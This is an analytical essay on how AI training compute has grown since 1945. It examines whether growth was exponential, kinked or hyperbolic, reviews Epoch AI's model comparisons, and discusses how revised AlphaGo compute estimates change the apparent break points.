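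Growth after 1945 was not constant either. Computations per dollar doubled about every 22 months from 1945 to 1980 and every 13 months afterwards. In a regression that let the trend change every ten years, Nordhaus found significant accelerations in 1945 and 1985, with slower growth in the 1970s. A second method put the slowdown in both the 1960s and the 1970s, and Nordhaus couldn't explain it. A temporary slowdown fits neither description well, since a single post-war era would have one growth rate and smooth acceleration would never slow down. The record of training compute begins in 1950, so it doesn't cover the 1945 acceleration.

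Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) compared several of the candidate curves directly in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*. They used six historical series, one for performance and one for performance relative to cost in each of data storage, data transmission and calculation speed. Five of the series went back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the machines that were better than all earlier ones, which makes their data more like a record of the largest AI models than a record of all notable ones.

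They began with a formula that includes both the exponential and the hyperbola:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, α and β set the level and pace of growth, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. A positive λ gives slower-than-exponential growth, and a negative λ gives a hyperbola with n = −1/λ. The hyperbola in the illustration has a λ of about −0.05, so even a small departure from zero can matter greatly in the long run. Testing for constant exponential growth means testing whether λ is zero.

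Nagy and colleagues also allow errors around the trend to be correlated over time. If one record-setting machine lies above the trend, the next probably does too, so two neighbouring points give less evidence about the trend than two independent ones would. A test that ignores this can overstate how certain a curve is.

In all six series, λ was negative and statistically significant, which means that doubling times had been shrinking and constant exponential growth did not fit. But a kinked exponential also fit all six better than the simple exponential did, and the improvement was statistically significant even after allowing for its two extra parameters.

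Choosing between the replacements was much harder. Nagy and colleagues compared them with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC):

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of data points) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

The likelihood measures how probable the data are under the fitted model. A better fit lowers the score and each extra parameter raises it, so lower is better. The kinked exponential scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the hyperbola scored better than an exponentially rising rate in four, but all of these differences were too small to support a ranking. The curves were close together over the period with data and diverged widely when extended a few decades into the future.

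The dates at which the hyperbolas reached infinity were too uncertain to mean anything, as in the illustration. Nagy and colleagues offered a possible reason to expect such a curve. In their appendix, they model each new record as depending on many separate steps, with the last step to finish setting its date. Depending on how the finishing times are distributed, growth is slower than exponential, exactly exponential or hyperbolic. The mechanism allows a hyperbola but does not favour it over an exponential.

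They were wary of the kinked exponential despite its better scores. They argued that if we allow two trends, we have no reason to rule out a third, so a kinked line is likely to predict poorly unless something explains the kink. Unlike Nordhaus, they also declined to treat their breakpoints as technological revolutions. Their objection is fair when a breakpoint comes only from curve fitting, but it is weaker when independent evidence dates the cause, as it does for the arrival of electronic computers. For training compute, a good fit with a kink in 2010 would therefore not be enough to establish an era.

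### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for the full record of training compute. Epoch AI raised the possibility of smooth acceleration in 2024 and said it would investigate this in future work. In the same article, it fitted a hyperbola, a kinked exponential and a discontinuous exponential, but only to models from 2010 onwards. Its current trend analysis also starts in 2010.

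Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this kind of test to a different quantity. It compares eight curves on four measures of what AI models can do, mostly with data from 2023 onwards. It fits each curve to the early part of the data, measures how badly the curve predicts the following months, then adds one more observation and repeats. This guards against a weakness that Nagy and colleagues acknowledged in their own work, which is that a curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly. On three of the four measures, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before they answer) and one for the rest. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

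The same method would be hard to apply to seventy years of training compute because it needs enough early data to fit each curve before making predictions. Nineteen models might be enough to fit a straight line, but they are too few to estimate the curvature of a quadratic or a hyperbola reliably. A kinked line fitted only to data from before its first kink can't predict that kink. In practice, the test would have to begin after 2010, when most of the change being studied had already happened.

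Fitting every curve to the whole record at once has a different problem, which is that most of the data are recent. Of the 117 models in the main regressions by Sevilla and colleagues, 98 date from 2010 or later, and the imbalance in Epoch AI's database is even larger. A curve could get the best score by matching small changes in the last fifteen years, even if it fit the first sixty badly. Giving each decade equal weight would correct this, but the result would then depend heavily on a few models from the 1950s and 1960s, whose compute estimates are the least reliable.

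The most useful step would be to estimate training compute for more early models. A sample of 70 would require usable estimates for about a third of the pre-2010 models already in Epoch AI's database.

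## What did the statistical comparisons find after 2010?

The clearest change since 2010 is that growth in training compute slowed among the largest models in about 2018. This finding comes from Epoch AI's 2024 comparison, though its scores probably overstate the evidence. In the same comparison, one constant growth rate described notable models as a whole about as well as any alternative.

Epoch AI used compute estimates for 333 notable models from 2010 to May 2024 to compare a simple exponential with a kinked exponential, a discontinuous exponential and a hyperbola. For the kinked and discontinuous exponentials, it searched for the break date with the best score that left at least ten models on each side.

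### Three ways to score a curve

BIC adds a penalty for each parameter equal to the natural logarithm of the number of data points, which is 5.8 for 333 models. An extra parameter improves the score only if it reduces the squared error by more than about 1.7%.

We can turn a difference between two BIC scores into rough odds:

odds in favour of the lower score ≈ exp(difference ÷ 2)

A difference of 2 gives odds of about 3 to 1, and a difference of 10 gives about 150 to 1. The formula assumes the two curves are equally plausible before considering the data. It is also an approximation, so very large odds indicate little more than a strong preference, and only if the assumptions behind the score are right.

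Ten-fold cross-validation has no explicit charge for parameters. It tests each curve on data that played no part in fitting it:

1. Divide the models into ten groups.
2. Fit the curve to nine of them.
3. Predict the training compute of the models in the remaining group, and record the squared errors.
4. Repeat until every group has had its turn, then average the errors.

This is an easier test than forecasting, because predicting a 2016 model from a curve fitted to models from 2015 and 2017 requires only interpolation.

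Epoch AI's bootstrap resembles the one Sevilla and colleagues used, but it compares whole curves as well as slopes. Each of its 1,000 resamples has 333 models drawn at random, with repeats allowed, so each one leaves out about 37% of the models. Epoch AI fitted all the curves to each resample, searched again for the best break dates, and counted how often each curve beat the simple exponential. It took the intervals from the spread of the results.

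Epoch AI calls these 90% intervals in its tables but 80% intervals in the text that introduces the tables, and the growth rate for top language models has the same interval under both labels. For the frontier models, the usual formula for the error of a slope is somewhat more consistent with 90%. The intervals can safely be assumed only to cover at least 80%.

### What Epoch AI found

The table gives each curve's BIC score minus that of the simple exponential, so a negative number means the curve scored better than the exponential. The frontier row leaves out two outliers, the Go-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

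| Record | Growth a year, simple exponential | Kink | Jump | Hyperbola | Best date for a kink | Growth a year after the kink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 4.1x | +6.2 | +9.5 | +2.7 | December 2018 | 5.6x |
| Frontier models | 5.3x | −20.9 | −19.2 | +39.1 | January 2018 | 4.2x |
| Notable language models since June 2017 | 9.5x | +10.5 | +12.1 | +10.5 | September 2019 | 6.5x |
| Ten largest language models at each date since June 2017 | 10.0x | −14.9 | −15.5 | +18.7 | June 2020 | 5.0x |

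Among notable models, the odds favour the simple exponential by about 4 to 1 over the hyperbola, 23 to 1 over the kink and 110 to 1 over the jump. Cross-validation barely distinguishes the four curves, giving average squared errors of 3.24 for the hyperbola, 3.27 for the simple exponential and the kink, and 3.28 for the jump. A typical model lies about 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 60, from any of these curves. This much scatter makes a modest change in growth rate hard to see.

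In the bootstrap, the hyperbola beats the simple exponential in 24% of resamples, the kink does so in 42% and the jump in 46%, so the curves that score worst on the full data win most often. This is largely a side effect of resampling. Some AI models appear more than once in a resample, where they count as extra evidence, and a line with a movable break can bend towards them. On the full data, the jump scores 9.5 points worse than the simple exponential, which is outside the bootstrap interval of 13.1 points better to 9.0 points worse. The bootstrap is therefore biased towards breaks, and 46% is not the probability that one occurred.

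The hyperbola won 24% of resamples, which also adds little to its BIC score, because with a normal approximation we would expect a curve with that score to win about 26%. Still, there are other slight signs of acceleration among notable models. In the best fit with a kink, growth speeds up from somewhat below 4.1x a year to 5.6x. A simple exponential fitted only to models released before mid-2020 gives 3.2x, with an interval of 2.7x to 3.8x. Epoch AI's later headline rate of 4.4x is slightly higher than 4.1x, but it lies within the 2024 interval of 3.7x to 4.6x.

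A smooth acceleration could easily go undetected in this record. If notable models were evenly spread over the period, the 95% margin of error on a change in growth rate between its first and second halves would be about 0.19 orders of magnitude a year. In the earlier illustration, the quadratic's growth rate rises by 0.10 between the midpoints of the two halves, and the exponentially rising rate increases by 0.19. The first change would probably be missed, and the second would be borderline. Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't rule out an acceleration, which seems right.

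### A slowdown at the frontier

For frontier models, the kink model scores 20.9 points better than the simple exponential, or about 35,000 to 1, and it scores better in every resample. Epoch AI labels it "discrete acceleration" in its table, which is misleading here because the growth rate falls at the break. The best estimate for the date of the break is January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019.

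Growth after the break is 4.2x a year (interval 3.6x to 4.9x). The table doesn't include the rate before the break, but the other slopes imply that it was about 6.5x. The doubling time therefore lengthened from about four and a half months to just under six. This change is much smaller than the one around 2010, when the growth rate nearly quadrupled.

A later Epoch AI analysis of 63 frontier models since 2018 also gives growth of 4.2x a year, with 80% of bootstrap results between 3.7x and 4.6x. It uses the same database, and its 2018 start date was chosen rather than estimated, so it doesn't test the date of the break. But it shows that the recent growth rate doesn't depend on fitting a break.

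We can't tell from the data whether the slope changed, the level changed, or both. The jump model scores only 1.7 points worse than the kink model, which means odds of about 2 to 1 in favor of the kink. In the jump model, the break comes in August 2018 and growth afterwards is 4.8x a year, much closer to the 5.3x of the simple exponential. Someone who preferred this model could reasonably say that the growth rate hardly changed.

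The hyperbola scored 39.1 points worse than the simple exponential, a gap so large that the fit itself looks restricted. A hyperbola that reaches infinity in the very distant future is almost a straight line on a logarithmic scale, like an exponential. If Epoch AI used the usual three-parameter form and let that date vary freely, the hyperbola should have scored at most about 4.6 points worse, the penalty for one extra parameter. Perhaps the fit excluded distant dates or stopped before reaching them. The frontier data are still evidence against noticeable hyperbolic acceleration since 2010, because growth slowed, but the evidence is not as strong as the odds of 300 million to 1 implied by the score.

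Language models show a similar pattern. Notable language models as a whole show no good evidence of a break, but growth among the ten largest slowed around June 2020, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. Growth after that was 5.0x a year, compared with 10.0x for a simple exponential over the whole period. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still put growth among the five largest language models since 2020 at 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Language models started well below the frontier and had caught up by about 2020, so this isn't a second, independent slowdown of the frontier.

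### Lohn's earlier result

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reported a kink at the frontier several months before Epoch AI did. Lohn had also co-written the 2022 paper that argued OpenAI's fast trend could not last.

Lohn kept only models that had used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. A kinked line with a slowdown beat a straight line by 32 BIC points, or about 9 million to 1. Lohn also used the Akaike Information Criterion, which charges two points for each parameter however large the dataset is, and put the chance that the straight line was better at one in fifty million. Epoch AI cites the same BIC figure and places Lohn's slowdown after around 2017. (It describes the filter as models "within 10%" of the previous record, which would be a far stricter rule.)

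Lohn used Epoch AI's data, so the two results support each other less than results from separate datasets would. Lohn's filter is more sensitive to outliers than a top-ten list, because one exceptionally large model raises the threshold for every later model but takes up only one place in the list. Lohn thought that growth might be smoother among all models than among just the largest, but that this would be difficult to test without a representative dataset.

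### Did growth change, or the scatter?

The published results are hard to reconcile. If the scatter around the line was the same throughout, the kinked model's lead of 20.9 points would mean that it cut the squared error for frontier models by about 30%. But by a rough calculation, a slowdown from 6.5x to 4.2x a year would cut it by only about 8%. In cross-validation, the error fell by only 4%, from 0.53 to 0.51.

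The answer may be that Epoch AI counted one parameter too many for both the kink and the jump. It doesn't list its parameter counts, but we can work them out by comparing the BIC scores with the p-values in the same tables. Relative to the simple exponential, it counted three extra parameters for the kink, four for the jump and one for the hyperbola. A kink should need only two extra parameters, a second slope and a date, and a jump should need three.

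The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI estimated the scatter separately before and after the break. This would add one parameter each to the kink and the jump, but none to the hyperbola. It would also improve the score of a broken line whenever the scatter changed, even if the growth rate didn't. The reported lead would require frontier models to lie typically about one order of magnitude from the line before 2018 and about half an order of magnitude from it afterwards. That is plausible because Epoch AI had far fewer models to choose from in the early years, when even a fairly small one could make the top ten.

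If this is right, the change in growth improves the fit by only about 8 points, while the penalty for its two parameters is about 9, so the kink and the straight line would score roughly the same. That would explain why the kink helped so little in cross-validation. This is a reconstruction from published figures, and the exact numbers depend on how the AI models are spread over time.

I think these figures still make a slowdown more likely than not, because the interval for growth since 2018 only just reaches the bottom of the interval for the whole period. But the odds must be far below 35,000 to 1.

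The case for a slowdown is stronger for the largest language models, where growth changed more. The same calculation gives a reduction in squared error of about a quarter, and the cross-validation error fell by 18%, from 0.51 to 0.42. Most of the kink's advantage for these models probably comes from slower growth.

For the top models from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI kept the simple exponential even though the jump's BIC was better by 33.7 points, because the jump had a higher cross-validation error. By the same standard, the kink passes narrowly for frontier models, with a slightly lower error than the simple exponential, but the jump fails, with an error of 0.54.

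### Searching for a break

Epoch AI also compared the curves with a chi-squared test, which estimates how often the extra parameters would improve the fit this much by chance alone. For notable models, the p-values are 0.011 for the kink and 0.008 for the jump. Researchers would usually call both significant, even though the simple exponential has the better BIC score.

These p-values are hard to interpret because Epoch AI chose the break date by searching for the best one, while an ordinary test assumes that the date was fixed in advance. If a search amounted to ten independent tries, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Neighbouring dates give similar results, so a search over hundreds of dates is equivalent to far fewer independent tries, though still more than one.

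Another problem is that the usual chi-squared theory assumes every parameter has a true value even if the simpler model is correct, but the break date has no true value if there was no break. Statisticians associate this theoretical problem with Robert Davies.

Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, describe how econometricians dealt with this. In 1960 Quandt proposed computing the test statistic at every permitted break date and using the largest. That maximum has to clear a higher threshold than a statistic for one date chosen beforehand, and in 1993 Andrews worked out the general theory of how large it tends to be by chance. Bai and Perron extended the approach to several breaks in 1998.

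Another solution is to simulate data without a break. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, recommend a bootstrap that works roughly like this:

1. Fit a line without a break to the whole record.
2. Multiply each model's distance from the line by a random number that averages zero, and add the result back to the line. This makes an artificial record with similar scatter and no break.
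3. Search the artificial record for its best break.
4. Repeat this several hundred times, and see how often the artificial breaks look as strong as the real one.

Epoch AI's bootstrap resampled the actual data. This shows how consistently a kinked trend is preferred when the set of AI models changes slightly, but not how often a search would find an equally good kink if growth had been constant. Although the kink was preferred in 100% of the frontier resamples, that result is therefore less conclusive than it sounds.

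A crude way to correct for the search is to multiply the p-value by the number of dates searched. This is far too strict when neighbouring dates give similar results, so the search does not undermine any result that remains significant after the correction. Neither break among notable models remains significant. The frontier kink does, because its published p-value is about 0.00000015 and there were fewer than a hundred dates to search. But if a change in scatter produced most of that result, the slowdown alone would have a p-value of around 0.005 at a date fixed in advance, and it would not be significant after the same correction.

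BIC has a related weakness. Analysts usually count a break date as one parameter, which *GRACE*, a 2026 paper on locating breaks, calls an explicit extension of the original criterion. But searching over dates gives more chances to fit noise than estimating an ordinary parameter. According to *Nonparametric maximum likelihood approach to multiple change-point problems* (2014), traditional BIC tends to select some spurious breaks.

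Boldea and Hall describe a modified score that penalizes a break date three times as heavily as an ordinary coefficient. If Epoch AI counted the date as one ordinary coefficient, switching to the modified score would add about 12 points to the kink's score for notable models and 9 for frontier models. The kink would fall further behind among notable models, and its lead among frontier models would shrink from 20.9 points to about 12. The larger penalty may be too harsh for a kink, because it comes from work on breaks that allow a jump. Moving the date of a kink slightly changes the fit only slightly, so the date behaves more like an ordinary coefficient.

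### One break at most

Epoch AI allowed at most one break in each series, which favours constant growth over several short eras. If growth sped up for three years and then returned to its old rate, even the best model with one break would fit poorly, and the comparison might select the simple exponential. Casini and Perron note that tests for one break can lose much of their power when there are two.

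The comparison also leaves open whether the frontier slowed abruptly. A kink in 2018 did better than a straight line and a hyperbola, but a hyperbola can only speed up, and the comparison included no other smooth curve. A curve whose growth rate declined gradually between, say, 2014 and 2022 might fit as well as the kink, and could do so with fewer parameters. The result is therefore some evidence of a slowdown but almost none of a boundary between two eras.

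Requiring at least ten models on each side of a break affects the two records differently. Econometricians usually require each segment to contain at least 15% of the data, according to Boldea and Hall. Ten models are only 3% of the 333 notable models, so chance variation near the end of the record can easily look like a break. In the bootstrap, the interval for growth after the kink extends to 107,494x a year, and the interval for growth after the jump extends above 100 million x a year. Such rates are possible only if the search sometimes picks a handful of models released within a few months of each other. This probably inflates the share of resamples in which a break wins.

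Ten frontier models make up about 10% of the frontier data and span roughly a year and a half at the average pace. A change in growth after late 2022 would have left too few models to fit a separate trend, so the comparison could hardly have detected it. The ten-model minimum therefore makes a single, older break the more likely result.

### Are the frontier models independent?

Whether a model counts as frontier depends on the models before it, so a burst of very large models raises the threshold for the next few years. Developers also tend to train several models of similar size on the same hardware. Errors around the trend are therefore probably correlated. Nagy and colleagues allowed for such correlation in their hardware series.

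Part of the slowdown may come from how the list started. If Epoch AI began the list in 2010, the first ten models qualified however small they were, and the size needed to qualify then rose quickly as larger models replaced them. Growth in the early years would look faster and more scattered than it was, and both effects would favour a break in the trend.

Casini and Perron warn that tests for breaks can become unreliable when errors are strongly correlated. We can estimate the possible effect by starting from the 20.9-point lead. If the correlation between one model's error and the next is a third, and shrinks by the same factor with each later model, the record carries about as much information as half as many independent models. The lead then falls to about 6 points. If the correlation is a half, the lead falls to about 1 point.

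Nobody seems to have published an estimate of this correlation for frontier models. Epoch AI's bootstrap drew models one at a time, which breaks up runs of high or low values and probably makes its intervals too narrow. Boldea and Hall suggest resampling the errors in blocks, which keeps neighbouring errors together. They expect this to give valid tests for breaks, though they say this has not yet been proved.

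## How far do the boundaries move when the data change?

The boundaries after 2010 depend mostly on which models count as the frontier and on the compute estimates for two Go-playing programs that DeepMind published in 2017. On Epoch AI's current estimates, the jump in late 2015 almost disappears. The slowdown around 2018 becomes much milder among record-holders but remains visible in the top ten.

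### Three ways to pick the largest models

Researchers have used three main criteria to pick out the largest models: whether a model set a new record, whether it met the 0.76 rule of Sevilla and colleagues, or whether it was among the ten largest to date.

Epoch AI applied the 0.76 rule and the top-ten rule to the same data, from 2010 to May 2024. The 0.76 rule gave growth of 3.7x a year (90% interval 3.4x to 4.0x), and the top-ten rule gave 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x). Over fourteen years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 150.

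The 0.76 rule compares each model with its contemporaries, so its threshold moves with their average. As long as the spread around that average stays about the same, training compute for the selected models has to grow roughly as fast as for notable models in general, which is 4.1x a year. The rule can identify models that were unusually large for their time, but their growth rate adds little to what we know from notable models as a whole.

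The threshold for the top ten started very low in 2010 and can only rise, which adds to the measured growth of frontier models. A typical notable model lies about 1.8 orders of magnitude from the trend line. If frontier models started on the line and ended that far above it fourteen years later, they would grow 5.5x a year instead of 4.1x, even if the spread of notable models around the line stayed the same. This is enough to explain the whole difference between frontier and notable models, so the 5.3x figure is not evidence that the leading developers scaled up faster than everyone else.

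The estimated growth rate also depends on the end date. Epoch AI found that frontier models' training compute grew 6.9x a year when it counted only models released before mid-2020, and 5.3x a year when it added four more years of data.

In the smaller dataset that Sevilla and colleagues used, the compute of record-setting models doubled every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016 and every 8.5 months from 2016 to 2022. (The paper's text gives one year for the later period, but the start and end points in its table imply a figure closer to 8.5 months.) A single exceptional project can hide several years of growth in record-setters. When the researchers removed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the later doubling time fell to 7.5 months and the number of record-setters rose from seven to nine, presumably because four smaller models became records once those two were gone.

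### Moving the cut-offs

Sevilla and colleagues tried two lower cut-offs for their large-scale models. These are the results for 2016 to 2022:

| Cut-off | Large-scale models | Doubling time | 95% interval | Doubling time of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months | 7.6 to 21.9 | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months | 7.8 to 19.5 | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months | 8.3 to 22.1 | 6.7 months |

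The doubling times hardly change, but this is weak evidence that large-scale models form a separate group, because two groups cut from a single bell curve would be about as stable. Lowering the cut-off on a bell curve from 0.76 to 0.54 standard deviations above the mean would only shrink the distance between the two groups' averages from 1.72 to 1.66 standard deviations.

The number of models in each row is more informative. Twelve of the 83 models lie between 0.54 and 0.76, the band that separates large-scale models from the rest, where a bell curve would put about six. We would expect few models in this band if large-scale models were a distinct group. Sevilla and colleagues may have picked 0.54 because it takes in the borderline cases, which would inflate the count. None of the cut-offs could have moved the boundary itself, because they applied the rule only to models from after 2016.

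Epoch AI also checked its own definition by varying the list from five models to twenty. Growth stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year. At every length, a line with a jump scored better than a simple exponential in 100% of resamples, with a BIC lead of 38 to 53 points.

Defining the frontier as the top five or the top twenty models makes little difference, partly because each larger list includes every model in the smaller ones. The check also seems to have included AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero throughout, because the BIC lead for the top ten is about 40 points, close to what Epoch AI found with those two systems and about twice what it found without them.

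### What the two Go programs do to the break

Epoch AI left both systems out of its preferred fit for frontier models because game-playing systems like these are untypical of modern machine learning, and because they distorted the trend on their own:

| Frontier models, 2010 to May 2024 | Without the two systems | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Growth a year, simple exponential | 5.3x | 5.3x |
| BIC of the kink, relative to the simple exponential | −20.9 | −37.9 |
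| BIC of the jump, relative to the simple exponential | −19.2 | −44.2 |
| Growth a year after the kink | 4.2x | 3.3x |
| Growth a year after the jump | 4.8x | 4.4x |
| Interval for the date of the kink | October 2016 to August 2019 | December 2016 to January 2018 |

Including the two systems, out of roughly a hundred models, leaves the overall growth rate the same but changes almost everything about the break. The odds shift from slightly favouring a kink to favouring a jump by about 23 to 1.

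They also narrow the interval for the date of the kink from almost three years to thirteen months, which makes the date look much more certain. I wouldn't put much weight on that, because two very high points in 2017 will make almost any fitted line bend soon afterwards, regardless of how much compute the other models used.

The jump at the break is almost certainly downward. In both columns, growth after the break is faster when the two lines don't have to meet, and a steeper line fitted to the same later models must start lower. A drop in the compute of new frontier models looks more like a return to normal after a few exceptional projects than the start of a new era.

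Epoch AI's reason for leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero would also apply to others that it kept. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, also learned largely by playing against themselves. The two AlphaGo systems stood out for their size as well as their type. Epoch AI excluded them again in a later comparison of Chinese models with models from elsewhere, saying it was following its previous work.

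### A 300-fold revision

Epoch AI has since greatly lowered its estimates for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which largely removes the problem. Earlier analyses put AlphaGo Zero at around 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and an Epoch AI article on large-scale models described the two systems as the first to use more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. Epoch AI's current list gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Master.

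The change came after October 2024 and no later than November 2026. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* still counted two models from 2017 above 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI doesn't seem to have published a reason for the change. Its *Changelog* has three entries from June 2024 to July 2025, and none mentions AlphaGo or self-play. But these entries mostly cover the documentation and the table's layout, so a change to individual estimates might not appear there.

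Epoch AI's written definitions of training compute also don't mention the compute that a system uses to generate games for its own training, so they don't settle whether to count it. As of May 2024, the *Epoch Database Guide* defined training compute as pretraining plus finetuning, which is further training of a model that already works. The current documentation puts finetuning in a separate column.

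The estimate for AlphaGo Zero fell by a factor of about 300, which suggests that the lower figure leaves out the compute used to generate its training games. Epoch AI's formula for counting operations covers the equivalent of three forward passes for each training example, whereas AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, ran its network about 800 times to choose a single move. If training then uses each position about once, generating the games takes around 270 times as much compute as learning from them.

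I therefore guess that the current figure leaves out the self-play games, but the match could be a coincidence, and the two systems did not work in exactly the same way. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are still high on the list, at 1.1 × 10²³ and 6.7 × 10²² FLOP. That could still fit my guess, because AlphaStar and OpenAI Five didn't search through hundreds of possibilities before each action, so their games took much less compute relative to the learning.

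There is a reasonable case for either way of counting. DeepMind had to generate the games to train the system, and the games depended on how well the system played at the time, so they belong in any account of what the project required. On the other hand, nobody counts the effort of writing the text that language models learn from. The same question now comes up for language models trained with reinforcement learning, which generate some of their own training material.

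The choice greatly changes the early record. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, but Epoch AI's current figures put the ratio at about 1,400. On those figures, AlphaGo Zero ranked fifth in training compute among notable models when it came out, and AlphaGo Master was barely in the top ten. Neither is an outlier any more, so Epoch AI's 2024 fit that excludes them is the better guide to what the current data would show.

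### Record-holders before and after the revision

The largest model of its time shows the effect most clearly. To get the doubling time between two record-holders, we divide the months between them by the number of doublings:

doubling time = months ÷ log₂(later compute ÷ earlier compute)

GNMT, in the table below, is a translation system that Google published in September 2016. It used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

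| Estimates | From | To | Months | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | AlexNet | AlphaGo Zero | 61 | 18.7 | 3.2 months |
| Old | AlphaGo Zero | GPT-3 | 31 | 0.6 | 53 months |
| Current | AlexNet | GNMT | 48 | 13.8 | 3.5 months |
| Current | GNMT | GPT-3 | 44 | 5.6 | 7.9 months |

On the old figures, growth in the largest training runs nearly stopped after 2017, as Lyzhov had argued. But GPT-3 used only a little more compute than AlphaGo Zero, so a small change in either estimate greatly changes the 53-month doubling time. With OpenAI's estimate of about 1.5 × 10²³ for AlphaGo Zero, the doubling time falls to 30 months.

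On the current figures there is still a slowdown, but a far milder one. The doubling time increases a little more than twofold, compared with about seventeenfold on the old figures. (AlexNet was not quite a record-holder on the current list, because an image model from July 2012 had used slightly more compute. If we start from that model, the first doubling time is 3.8 months instead of 3.5.)

Even this slowdown depends on where we divide the period. GNMT held the record until May 2018, when the image model ResNeXt-101 used 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. If we divide the period at ResNeXt-101 instead of GNMT, the doubling time is 4.7 months before the division and 4.8 months from there to GPT-3, so there is almost no slowdown. Because records rise in steps, a period looks slow if it starts at the top of a big step, which counts toward the period before, and fast if it starts at the end of a plateau.

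The tenth-largest model to date is a steadier measure than the largest. We can read it off the current list at three dates:

| Start of | Largest model so far | Tenth-largest so far | Growth a year of the tenth-largest since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 6.0 × 10¹⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | |
| 2018 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 6.7x |
| 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.8x |

The revision hardly affects the tenth-largest model. With AlphaGo Zero at 2 × 10²³ and AlphaGo Master also above 10²³, the record at the start of 2018 would be about thirty times higher, but the tenth-largest model's compute would rise only from 3.4 × 10²⁰ to 3.8 × 10²⁰.

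By this measure, growth slowed after 2018 by roughly as much as in Epoch AI's kinked fit. The early rate is somewhat suspect because the list has only 18 models from before 2013, so tenth place was then close to the middle of the list. But growth from 2015, when the list had 42 models, to 2018 was even faster, at 8.3x a year. A slowdown at the frontier therefore seems to hold in the revised data, although three dates are too few to show whether it was sudden.

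### Was there a jump in late 2015?

The current estimates do much more damage to the boundary in late 2015. The best evidence for it was the thousandfold gap between the lines that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to record-setting models before and after 2016. These are the records around that date on the current list from Epoch AI:

| Date | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase over the previous record |
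|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | SPPNet | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3x |
| September 2014 | VGG16 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5x |
| September 2014 | Seq2Seq LSTM | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.7x |
| December 2014 | SNM-skip | 3.0 × 10²⁰ | 5.4x |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.3x |
| January 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 5.0x |
| September 2016 | GNMT | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 3.5x |

Sevilla and colleagues started their Large-Scale Era with AlphaGo Fan, the first version of AlphaGo. On the current figures, it beat the previous training compute record by about a quarter. The record rose fastest in the second half of 2014, when a series of image and language models raised it almost ninetyfold in less than six months. Anyone using this list to mark the arrival of very large models would probably put the boundary a year earlier.

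The size of the jump depends heavily on SNM-skip, a Google language model. Without it in the data, AlphaGo Fan would have been about seven times larger than the previous record-holder, which is a noticeable step but far less than a thousandfold.

Part of the difference probably comes from having more data. The current list has 53 models from 2010 through 2015, compared with 20 in the 2022 regressions, so later additions may have filled a gap that had appeared by chance.

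The revision also weakens one objection to the Large-Scale Era, that growth within it slowed sharply after 2017. In the older figures, much of the early growth came from successive versions of AlphaGo. In the current figures, their training compute rose only from 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Fan to 6.5 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Zero two years later. Growth within the era may therefore have been steadier than it looked, but the revision also removes most of the jump that was supposed to begin the era.

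None of this affects the bend around 2010. The revised systems came out years later, and the record-setters in the 2022 paper also show it.

### When language models caught up

A change in the mix of models can also look like a change in the growth rate. From June 2017 to May 2024, training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year (90% interval 7.4x to 12.2x), more than twice the rate for notable models as a whole. Epoch AI suggested that compute for language models grew so fast because they were catching up with the frontier.

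In the current list, GPT-1, which OpenAI published in June 2018, used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-2 used about a hundred times as much eight months later, and by May 2020 GPT-3 had used 17,000 times as much as GPT-1. No developer could have sustained such fast growth for long, and it was possible only because GPT-1 used far less compute than companies could already afford.

Epoch AI's starting date exaggerates the growth in language models' compute. Epoch began with the transformer in June 2017, partly because it had compute estimates for only 21 earlier language models. One of those was presumably GNMT, which on current figures was the largest AI model of any kind until May 2018. GPT-1 used almost 400 times less compute than GNMT had used nearly two years before. The new transformer models therefore had to catch up to the frontier, where the largest language model had been all along. From GNMT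 to GPT-3, the compute of the largest language model grew only about 2.9x a year.

The growth rate for language models in general is also lower when measured over a longer period. The doubling time Sevilla and colleagues found for 2009 to 2022 is equivalent to about 5.7x a year.

Looking at a single family of models can mislead in the same way. Epoch AI found that training compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models grew 10.9x a year, but that estimate is based on only five models, and its interval runs from 4.0x to 62.6x. Compute for all of OpenAI's top models since August 2017 grew 5.3x a year (2.5x to 10.2x), the same rate as for the frontier as a whole.

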